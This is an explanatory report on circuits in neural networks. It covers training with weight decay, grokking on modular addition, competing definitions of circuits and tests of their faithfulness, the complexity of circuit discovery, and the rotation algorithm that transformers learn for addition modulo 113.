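# Circuits in neural networks and how their complexity shapes what a network learns

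## Weights, training, memorising and generalising

In machine learning, a circuit is a part of a trained neural network that carries out an identifiable computation. Two circuits can agree on every example in the training data but compute their answers differently. For example, one may reproduce a stored list of answers while the other applies a rule that also holds for inputs outside the list. Networks large enough to store the whole list often end up with the rule, and nobody has fully explained why. One proposal, developed mostly on very small networks, is that the rule produces equally confident answers from smaller weights, and training usually favours small weights. Judging that proposal requires a basic understanding of how a network computes and what training does to it.

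### How a network computes an answer

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every input number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns a negative total into zero and leaves a positive total alone. The number that comes out is the unit's activation. The second layer takes the first layer's activations as its inputs, and so on upwards. If h is the list of activations in one layer, the next layer computes

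next h = ReLU(W h + b)

where W is a table of weights and b a list of biases. The nonlinear step matters because a stack of plain weighted sums is itself only a weighted sum, however many layers it has. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters, and "the weights" often means all of them.

The final layer computes a weighted sum for each possible answer. This sum, called a logit, is the network's score for that answer, and the network outputs the answer with the highest logit. A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged. Multiplying every logit by 5 widens the differences, which pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1.

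### What training changes

Training starts from random weights and a set of examples with known answers. The cross-entropy loss on one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The training loss is the average over all the examples. Gradient descent calculates for each weight how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this thousands of times. One pass through the training set is an epoch. Many experiments on small networks use the whole set for every step, so each step is one epoch.

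Training accuracy is the share of training examples that the network gets right. Test accuracy is the share it gets right among examples held back from training. A network generalises when its test accuracy is high, and it has only memorised when its training accuracy is high but its test accuracy is no better than guessing. Cross-entropy on the training set is calculated without the held-back examples, so it is the same for a network that has learned a rule and one that has memorised a list of answers, if both give the same probabilities on the training examples.

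Most training adds a second term. The parameter norm, written ‖θ‖, is the square root of the sum of all the squared parameters. Weight decay penalises it. In the notation of Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*,

total loss = cross-entropy + (α/2) × ‖θ‖²

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The slope of the penalty with respect to a weight w is αw, so each step of plain gradient descent removes the same small fraction of every weight, on top of whatever the cross-entropy term does. A weight that does nothing to lower the cross-entropy dwindles towards zero. AdamW, the training method in many of the small experiments, rescales the gradient for each weight and applies the shrinkage separately, so the formula describes it only loosely.

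### Why a network that is always right keeps growing

A network that answers every training example correctly still has a cross-entropy loss above zero, because it gives the right answers probabilities below 1. For example, with two possible answers whose logits are 2 for the right one and 0 for the wrong one, the right answer gets probability 0.88 and the loss is 0.127. Doubling both logits, to 4 and 0, doesn't change the network's answer but lowers the loss to 0.018.

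Varma and colleagues prove the general result that if a classifier is right on all its training examples, multiplying its logits by any number above 1 lowers its cross-entropy on them. The loss on one example equals log(1 + Σ e^(wrong logit − right logit)), where the sum is over the wrong answers. When the classifier is right, every difference in that sum is negative, and the multiplication makes each one more negative. When the classifier is wrong, the multiplication can raise the loss. For example, with logit 0 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, doubling the logits raises the loss from 2.13 to 4.02.

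A network can scale up its logits by enlarging its weights. In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the logits by c^L. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that soon after training accuracy reaches 100%, gradient descent's updates line up with the direction in which the weights already point. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the updates and the weights reached 0.9. A similarity of 1 would mean that the updates only enlarge the weights.

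Weight decay has the opposite effect. Suppose the two-answer network has two layers and no biases, its squared norm is 10 when the logits are 2 and 0, and α is 0.01. Doubling the logits then requires multiplying the weights by √2, which doubles the squared norm.

| Logits (right, wrong) | Cross-entropy | Squared norm | Penalty | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 0 | 0.127 | 10 | 0.050 | 0.177 |
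| 4, 0 | 0.018 | 20 | 0.100 | 0.118 |
| 6, 0 | 0.002 | 30 | 0.150 | 0.152 |

The penalty rises by the same amount with every row, while the gain in cross-entropy shrinks toward zero. The total loss is lowest when the correct logit is about 3.7, so a network whose correct logit has grown past that point lowers its loss by reducing it.

Measurements on real training runs show the same two forces. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) tracked the margin by which the correct logit exceeded the others in networks trained on a small arithmetic task. The margin kept growing without weight decay but levelled off with it, at about 18 under AdamW's usual settings. The plateau's height depends on a small constant in the optimiser, so the table above shows the direction of the forces but does not predict the size of the margin in practice.

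### Networks can fit random labels

Classical learning theory attributes generalisation, or good performance on new examples, to limits on what a type of model can fit. If a class of models is too inflexible to match arbitrary answers, a good fit to a large training set is evidence that the model will also do well on new data.

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested whether image classifiers were limited in this way. They took CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, replaced every label with a random one, and trained standard networks on the result without retuning. A network with 1.6 million parameters fitted the random labels perfectly, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, no better than guessing. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training set, and between 86% and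 89% on the test set. The random labels slowed training by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million images in a thousand classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

The paper also proves that, for any n distinct examples of d numbers each, a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can produce any desired outputs. The construction is a lookup table made of ReLUs. It first projects the examples onto a line as n separate points, then gives each point its own ReLU unit, which switches on just before that point. The first example activates one unit, the second activates two, and so on. One can therefore set the output weights in order, each correcting the total at its own point without changing the earlier ones. For the CIFAR10 images, which Zhang and colleagues cropped to 2,352 numbers each, this takes about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in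 the experiment's network.

The networks had enough capacity to memorise the training labels, yet they generalised when trained on the true ones. Their perfect fit to the training data does not explain this, because they fitted the random labels just as perfectly. Weight decay was not the main reason either. In training without data augmentation, switching it off lowered test accuracy only from 86.03% to 85.75%, and with it on, most of the networks could still fit random labels, though one architecture, AlexNet, could not.

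A popular reply is that training is inherently biased towards simple solutions among those that fit the data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of models. They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual model, such as a low norm or a short description, to good generalisation. If they are right, appealing to simplicity explains little until somebody shows, for a particular task, what the simple solution is and why training arrives at it. Showing this requires a task small enough to analyse in detail.

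### Addition modulo 113

Addition modulo a prime number, usually 113, has served this purpose best. It works like a clock with 113 hours. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which is 37 past a full turn, so the answer is 37. Both inputs run from 0 to 112, which makes 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no hint that 5 comes after 4. There are 113 possible answers, so guessing scores about 0.9%. The researcher knows the rule and every answer, and can test the network on every pair left out of training.

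The standard set-up comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, using AdamW with strong weight decay. A transformer is a network that reads a sequence of symbols. It has layers of the kind described above, plus attention layers that move information between positions in the sequence. Their transformer represented each symbol by 128 numbers and had four attention heads and 512 ReLU units.

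Such a network is probably big enough to store the list. It has roughly 226,000 parameters, and storage per parameter can be measured by training networks on random answers and counting how many bits they can hold. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter for language models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found a much lower rate, about 0.78, for small transformers of the kind used to study modular arithmetic. Even at that rate, the network could hold about 177,000 bits. One answer out of 113 takes 6.8 bits, so storing the training pairs would take about 26,000 bits and storing the entire table about 87,000. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from a different family of transformers, but the margin is wide.

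### Grokking

In these runs, the network memorises the training pairs first and generalises much later. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported this effect and named it. Its most dramatic example was division modulo 97, with half of all the pairs used for training. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-back pairs barely rose until step 100,000, and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. The loss on the held-back pairs got worse for a long time before it got better, so someone watching the usual curves would have concluded that the network was overfitting and stopped the run long before it generalised.

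Networks trained on addition modulo 113 behave the same way. In Nanda and colleagues' runs, training accuracy quickly reached 100%, while test accuracy stayed low until about epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%. Manir and Rupa (2026) replicated the effect on addition modulo 97 in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, where the timing varied widely between runs. In their baseline run, a small network without attention memorised its training pairs by step 1,000 and passed 99% accuracy on the test pairs at step 33,000. When they repeated the experiment from five random starting points, three networks generalised within about 32,000 steps of memorising, one took 210,000, and one had still not generalised when training ended at step 400,000.

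The baseline run also stayed at a test accuracy of 19.9% before the jump. That is well above chance, which is about 1%, although Manir and Rupa call it near chance. The network probably reached this figure by memorisation alone. It adds the representations of the two inputs before doing anything else, so it must give the same answer to 3 + 8 and 8 + 3. The training set contains a fifth of all pairs, so about a fifth of the test pairs have their mirror image in it.

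Weight decay clearly affects the late jump, though the first reports disagree about how much. Power and colleagues found that, on a task of combining permutations, adding it more than halved the data needed for generalisation compared with most other changes they tried. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking on their task without regularisation, yet the million-step division run showed the jump without weight decay. Sometimes the jump does not happen. For the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks of Power and colleagues memorised their training examples but never generalised within the allotted training, even when given 95% of the table.

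A network trained on addition usually replaces its memorised list of answers with a general rule. Yet the list is already correct for every training pair once training accuracy reaches 100%, and the network has room to keep it. Why does more training on the same pairs lead to the rule, if both fit them equally well?

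## What counts as a circuit

A common answer is that the network contains two circuits, one for the list and one for the rule, and that further training strengthens the rule circuit and weakens the list circuit. This assumes that a network has parts we can distinguish and compare. Researchers use "circuit" for at least four kinds of part, and the evidence needed to show that a circuit exists depends on the definition.

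### Features joined by weights

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of image classifiers, introduced the term "circuit" for a subgraph of a network, made up of features and the weights that connect them. A feature here is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, often a single unit (a "neuron"), that responds to a recognisable property of the input, such as an edge or a floppy ear. Many of the circuits in the study contain fewer than a dozen features.

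One example is a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier. These neurons respond to curved boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds to one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. They take their input mainly from simpler curve and line detectors in an earlier layer.

InceptionV1 applies each detector at every position in the image, so the connection from an early curve detector to a later one is a 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each position of the early detector relative to the later one. When the two have the same orientation, the large positive weights lie along a curve of the shape they detect, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. The later neuron's total input is therefore high when the early detector is active at many points along the curve, which happens when short pieces of curve join into a longer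 one. If the early detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative, so a curve bending the opposite way lowers the total. The pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the later neuron.

To check this reading, Olah and colleagues set the weights by hand to carry out the same procedure, and the resulting neurons responded much like the originals. The account is incomplete because many smaller weights also feed into the curve detectors, and nobody has worked out what they do.

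### Circuits made of attention heads

In transformers, circuits also run through the attention layers, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out what they look like there. When the input is text, the symbols are tokens (words or pieces of words), and the transformer keeps a list of numbers, x, for each token. Every layer reads from these lists and adds its results to them. Each attention layer consists of attention heads that work in parallel. If token i receives information and token j supplies it, two matrices of weights in each head govern the transfer:

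attention score = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ

what token j supplies = W_OV xⱼ

The head computes a score for every token up to i, uses softmax to turn the scores into shares that add up to 1, and adds to xᵢ what each token supplies, weighted by its share. Elhage and colleagues call the path through W_QK the query-key circuit, which determines where the head attends. The path through W_OV is the output-value circuit, which determines what the head writes.

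Every head has both, whether or not it does anything a person would recognise, so these circuits are closer to anatomical parts than to explanations. Larger circuits form when a later head reads what an earlier head has written. The earlier output can alter the later head's query (what the receiving token matches against), its key (what the supplying token offers for matching) or its value (what the supplying token passes on). For keys, Elhage and colleagues measure the strength of the link as

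‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ × ‖W_OV‖)

where W_QK belongs to the later head, W_OV belongs to the earlier one, and ‖·‖ is the norm, as before. They subtract the value expected for random matrices of the same shape. A clearly positive result means that the later head reads from the directions into which the earlier head writes.

The best-known circuit of this kind, the induction circuit, uses two heads to continue a repeated sequence. Suppose a text contains "Dursley", split into the tokens "Durs" and "ley", and "Durs" appears again later.

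1. At the first "ley", a head in an early layer attends to the token before it and records there that this token was "Durs".
2. At the second "Durs", a head in a later layer (the induction head) computes a query that matches any position whose preceding token was "Durs". The first "ley" fits.
3. The induction head copies "ley" from that position and raises its logit.

Elhage and colleagues tested this account on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow others doesn't help. The induction heads still attended to the positions the account predicts. Their weights also supported the account. A matrix that copies tokens, or matches a token with itself, should have mostly positive eigenvalues, and the induction heads' matrices for both matching and copying had an extremely high share of positive eigenvalues.

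The term "induction head" now covers more than this two-head mechanism. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that it began as a loose label for behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. Later researchers usually identify induction heads by testing what they do on repeated random sequences, without tracing the weights.

Heads identified as induction heads matter in larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this by setting the output of every induction head to zero while language models predicted synthetic sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context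 Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found evidence in the weights of a simplified transformer trained on a minimal in-context learning task. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of all possible weight settings, and observed that only three of those dimensions account for the induction head.

### The parts that one behaviour depends on

In a larger model, researchers usually pick a behaviour first and then look for the components it needs. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) did this for GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

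Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads, and define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. They point out that this is coarser than the definition in *Zoom In*, where the nodes are features. To find a circuit, they worked backwards from the logits. At each step they replaced the signal from one head with its value on a sentence that used different names, and measured how much the logits changed.

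The circuit they found has 26 heads in seven classes. At the second "John", some heads detect the repetition and record where the name first occurred. Others carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it turns attention away from "John". "Name mover" heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it. Oddly, two other heads lower the logit of the correct name.

Wang and colleagues discovered the last class when they ablated all the name movers at once. They expected the behaviour to collapse, but the gap between the two names' logits shrank by only 5%, because other heads, which normally do something else, had taken over the copying. Wang and colleagues suspect that these backup heads result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. Backup heads complicate any definition based on ablation, because a component can produce most of a behaviour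 in the intact model even though removing it barely changes that behaviour.

### Any mechanism from input to logits

Varma and colleagues, whose theory this report examines, use the loosest definition, in which a circuit is any internal mechanism that maps inputs to logits. Each circuit is then a classifier with its own logits, loss and parameter norm. Varma and colleagues also use one symbol for a family of circuits, such as all those that implement the generalising algorithm.

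This lets them reason about memorising and generalising circuits without locating either. The difficulty comes when both are in the same network, because the norm of each then depends on how one divides the weights between them. If every weight belongs to only one circuit, the squared norms add up:

‖θ‖² = ‖θ_gen‖² + ‖θ_mem‖²

If the circuits share weights, so that θ = θ_gen + θ_mem, the sum of squared weights gains a cross term, 2 θ_gen · θ_mem. The amount one circuit adds to the sum then depends on the other circuit.

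| Definition | Parts | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Olah and colleagues | Features and the weights between them | Reading and editing the weights |
| Elhage and colleagues | Matrices within heads, and links between heads | Products of weight matrices |
| Wang and colleagues | Components needed for one behaviour | Ablation and patching |
| Varma and colleagues | Any mechanism from input to logits | Behaviour of the resulting classifier |

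### Pruned networks, modules and Boolean circuits

Pruning and lottery tickets are easy to confuse with circuits. Pruning removes weights from a network while preserving its accuracy. The remaining weights form a subgraph, but pruning doesn't require anyone to understand how it works. The "lottery ticket hypothesis", which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2019, is that a freshly initialised network contains small subnetworks that, trained alone from the same starting weights, match the accuracy of the whole network. A circuit differs from these subnetworks because it is part of what a trained network computes, rather than a good starting point for training.

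A module is a part of a network with clear boundaries, such as an attention layer. Circuits often cross such boundaries and can share components. For example, the indirect-object circuit includes induction heads, but in this circuit they pass on the position of a repeated name instead of predicting the next token.

A Boolean circuit is a mathematical object made of connected logic gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, and its size is the number of gates. A circuit in a neural network works with continuous activations and has no agreed unit of size, though researchers sometimes use a Boolean circuit to describe what it computes.

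### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a candidate circuit. Let F be the average amount by which the right name's logit exceeds the wrong one's. Let M be the whole model and C the circuit. They run C by ablating everything outside it. Ablating a head means replacing its activation with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserves the grammar but removes the information about which name was repeated. C ∖ K is the circuit with a set of heads K also ablated.

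- *Faithfulness*: F(C) is close to F(M).
- *Completeness*: for every set K of heads in C, F(C ∖ K) is close to F(M ∖ K).
- *Minimality*: for every head v in C, there is some set K of other heads in C such that ablating v changes F(C ∖ K) substantially.

Completeness is meant to detect redundancy. Suppose a model contains two copies of a circuit, either of which is enough to perform the task. A proposed circuit that includes only one copy is perfectly faithful. But ablating that copy disables the proposed circuit, while the full model can still perform the task using the other copy, so the proposed circuit is incomplete.

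The indirect-object circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. Every head in it passed the minimality test, though some had an effect of only about 1% of the model's logit difference. The circuit did worse on completeness. Removing random sets of heads from both the circuit and the model revealed no large discrepancy, but a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left the two differing by up to 3.09, almost the model's full logit difference. Faithfulness alone would also have favoured a worse circuit, a smaller one without the backup heads or the heads that lower the right logit. It came within 0.1 of the full model, against 0.46 for the larger circuit, but its incompleteness was easier to expose.

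*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) applied stricter statistical tests to six circuits. Two were synthetic, made by compiling a known program into a transformer's weights. The other four came from trained models: the indirect-object circuit, an induction circuit, a "docstring" circuit that predicts variable names in code documentation, and a "greater-than" circuit that completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

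The equivalence test requires the circuit to outscore the full model on about half the examples. The independence test removes the circuit and requires the remainder's score to be statistically independent of the full model's score. The minimality test adds random paths, presumed useless, to the circuit and checks whether removing each real connection does more damage than removing one of these paths.

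| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two synthetic circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The failed tests are stronger evidence than the passed ones. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data did not show that the circuit falls short of the ideal, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often flawed circuits pass those tests.

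They could remove about half the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about 20% of those in the indirect-object circuit, without much loss of faithfulness. This seems inconsistent with Wang and colleagues' minimality result. Part of the difference may be because Wang and colleagues could ablate other heads before testing a given one, and a backup head matters only once the regular heads are gone.

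Even so, the published circuits were far from arbitrary. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits 90% of the size of the model, and the induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits 30% of its size.

Ablation can give misleading results. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from a similar sentence with its key words changed, ablating the indirect-object circuit did more damage than ablating the complete model. The same happened with the greater-than circuit. The anomaly disappeared when they set the activations to zero instead, so the ablation method had caused it.

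### Many circuits for one behaviour

A network may contain several circuits that each reproduce the same behaviour perfectly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to test every possible subgraph, and 85 subgraphs computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate whose output matches the neuron's activations. They found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

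They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. One can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". For each algorithm, they looked for groups of neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. To pass their causal test, changing a step in the algorithm and making the matching change to the neurons had to give the same output. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 different ways in total to match their steps to neurons, so the test could not show which of the two the network was using.

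The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. The search required only that a circuit give correct outputs, not that it be complete or minimal, so adding one harmless connection to a perfect circuit produced a second perfect circuit. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, so few cases could reveal a wrong explanation. Consistent with this, the number of readings fell when Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute up to four logic gates at once. But choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation in their networks.

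### The difficulty of finding circuits

Nobody can list every subgraph of a large network, so researchers rely on approximate search methods. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved limits on such searches in multi-layer perceptrons, which are plain layered networks without attention. They showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network contains a circuit of at most u neurons that, run alone, gives the same output as the whole network on a particular input. Checking a proposed circuit is easy, but unless P = NP, no algorithm can find one in every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

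The problem is harder still if the circuit must agree with the network on all possible inputs. This version is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains NP and that most theorists believe is larger. The problem remains hard even for shallow networks, or if a circuit close to the smallest size is acceptable. Counting the circuits is also intractable, as is finding a small "necessary" circuit, meaning a set of neurons that overlaps with every circuit sufficient for the behaviour.

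A circuit that meets a weaker standard is easy to find. One can delete neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The remaining circuit works and needs at least one of its neurons, though others may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues call this a quasi-minimal circuit. They argue that a widely used automated method, which goes through components one by one and deletes those whose removal has little effect, is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find minimal ones. This would help explain why circuit searches often return connections that can be removed.

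The theorems concern the worst case, and trained networks might have some regularity that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Their distinction between particular inputs and all inputs also matters in practice, because a circuit can match the model on every sentence in a test set and still differ from it on other inputs.

### Neurons, features or sparse weights

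What counts as a circuit also depends on the units one chooses. Neurons are the obvious choice, but one neuron can respond to unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron that responds to five things feeds into another that responds to five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Such mixtures can arise when one layer has a neuron that detects cars, from windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, and the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues observed this in InceptionV1 and call it superposition. They suggest that it lets a network represent more features than it has neurons, as long as features that share neurons, such as cars and dogs, seldom appear together.

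Many researchers therefore switched from neurons to features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used similar features in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) to draw "attribution graphs" for Claude 3.5 Haiku. An attribution graph shows which features contributed to which others, and finally to the answer, for a single prompt. The features come from a substitute model trained to imitate parts of the original, so the researchers had to check their conclusions by suppressing or activating features in the original.

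Another approach is to train a network whose circuits are easier to find. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes ordinary networks as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". In the paper behind that announcement, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then pruned the model to the smallest circuit that reached a target loss.

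At a target loss of 0.15, these circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those pruned from ordinary models of comparable pretraining loss, according to results quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI experiment finds that sparse models could give AI builders the tools*. The researchers could make the circuits as accurate as they liked by including more connections, so the size of a circuit found this way depends on the accuracy required.

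In a post with the same title as the paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao wrote that the circuits hold across inputs, whereas an attribution graph describes one prompt. He added that many are simple enough to draw on a whiteboard. He also conceded that weight-sparse models are extremely expensive to train and run, and that the method will probably never produce frontier models directly. The small circuits therefore show what a network can learn when its connections are strongly constrained, and ordinary networks may organise the same computation differently.

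More recently, some researchers have returned to individual neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that the neurons in a language model's feed-forward layers (the layers without attention) describe its computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. A circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement.

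This result weakens the case against neurons as units, but a researcher who studies a neuron on only one task could still misjudge its role, because the neuron may act differently on other inputs. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* raises the same concern about circuits in general, and instead tests whether researchers can understand individual weights across the whole training distribution.

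### Is a circuit only in the eye of the analyst?

A sceptic can argue that circuits are products of the analysis, because researchers choose the behaviour, the units, the ablation method and the required accuracy, and then draw a diagram of whatever remains.

Olah and colleagues reply that claims about circuits are falsifiable. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when its weights change, and the hand-built curve detectors passed such a test. Wang and colleagues predicted that the model would make errors if the right name was repeated too, because their circuit finds the right name by ruling out the repeated one. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23%. With an extra mention of John instead, the share was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues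 admit that one could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit, but the control makes it unlikely that merely adding a sentence caused the errors.

A model can also have several circuits for one behaviour regardless of how anyone analyses it. GPT-2 small, for example, has backup heads, and a full account of the model has to include them. But redundancy doesn't explain the XOR networks, where two different algorithms fitted the same neurons equally well.

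For such cases, Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that there may be no need to choose between explanations if they all predict the network's behaviour and let people control it. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. This reply may satisfy someone who wants to repair or steer a model. But it is less useful for a theory in which training favours whichever circuit needs smaller weights, because two equally predictive diagrams can include different weights and so give different norms for the same behaviour.

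Finding the same circuit in separately trained networks would be better evidence. Olah and colleagues saw curve detectors in four image classifiers, though they call this evidence anecdotal. Networks trained on addition modulo 113 allow a stricter comparison, because a researcher can retrain them from new random weights and check a proposed circuit on all 12,769 possible inputs.

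## Two circuits that solve the same addition task

Nanda and colleagues made this comparison with one-layer transformers. After one network had generalised, they worked out its method from its weights and activations, then found the same method in four more networks trained from different random starting weights. The method treats addition modulo 113 as rotation around a circle. Nobody has a comparable account of the circuit the network uses earlier in training, when it has only memorised its examples.

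### Addition as rotation

Pick a whole number k, called the frequency, and let w = 2πk/113. Give each number n the angle wn on a circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and because 113 steps make exactly k full turns, 150 and 37 land on the same point. The network does this at several frequencies at once:

1. Its embedding, the table of weights that gives each input symbol its 128 numbers, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
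2. The attention heads and the ReLU layer form products of these values and combine them by the angle-addition identities:

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. The output weights contain cos(wc) and sin(wc) for every possible answer c, and compute

   cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a+b−c))

4. The logit of c is the sum of these cosines over all the frequencies the network uses.

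Each cosine reaches its maximum, 1, when a+b−c is a multiple of 113, which happens only for the right answer.

Take 100 + 50 at frequency 14, one of the five in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely. Each step of 1 turns the angle by 14/113 of a circle, or 44.6 degrees. Leaving out full turns, 100 sits at 140.2 degrees, with cosine −0.768 and sine 0.640, and 50 sits at 70.1 degrees, with cosine 0.341 and sine 0.940. The identities give

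cos(w·150) = (−0.768)(0.341) − (0.640)(0.940) = −0.86

sin(w·150) = (0.640)(0.341) + (−0.768)(0.940) = −0.50

which is the point at 210.3 degrees. The number 37 sits at the same angle, so its cosine in step 3 is 1. Its neighbour 38 scores only 0.712, but 45 scores 0.998. Eight steps of 14 make 112, one short of a full turn, so at this frequency 45 lies almost on top of 37. To make the right answer lead by 10, the network would have to multiply this cosine by about 6,500.

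Other frequencies place 45 elsewhere on the circle:

| Frequency | Answer 37 (right) | Answer 45 | Answer 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Sum | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

With all five frequencies, the wrong answers that come closest are 53 and 21, each 16 steps from 37. The right answer now leads them by 2.41, and multiplying the sum by about 4 raises that lead to 10. The table gives every frequency equal weight, but the trained network weights some more than others.

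### Evidence from the weights and from ablation

Step 2 needs multiplication, which a weighted sum cannot do but an attention head can, because it multiplies what a token supplies by that token's share of the attention. The share a head gives to the first number is close to 0.5 plus a wave in a, minus the same wave in b. The tokens also supply waves, so the head's output contains products such as cos(wa) cos(wb). Two of the four heads work this way. The other two have nearly identical outputs, and their shares always add up to about 1, so together they only enlarge the embeddings. Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay keeps the embeddings small and that the network uses these two heads to compensate.

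In the ReLU layer, 433 of the 512 neurons have activations that closely follow a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. The weights from these neurons to the logits consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder has less than 0.55% of the weights' norm.

The strongest descriptive result is that five cosine waves account for 95% of the variance in the output logits, which number about 1.44 million across every pair of inputs and every possible answer. This is a far stricter test than the XOR networks allowed, because they had only four possible inputs.

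A good fit could still miss what the network relies on, so Nanda and colleagues also ablated parts of the computation. When they kept only the terms at the five key frequencies in the logits, the loss on held-back pairs fell by 70%. Deleting any one key frequency raised the loss considerably, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. When they removed the ten patterns from the ReLU layer's output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among 113 answers.

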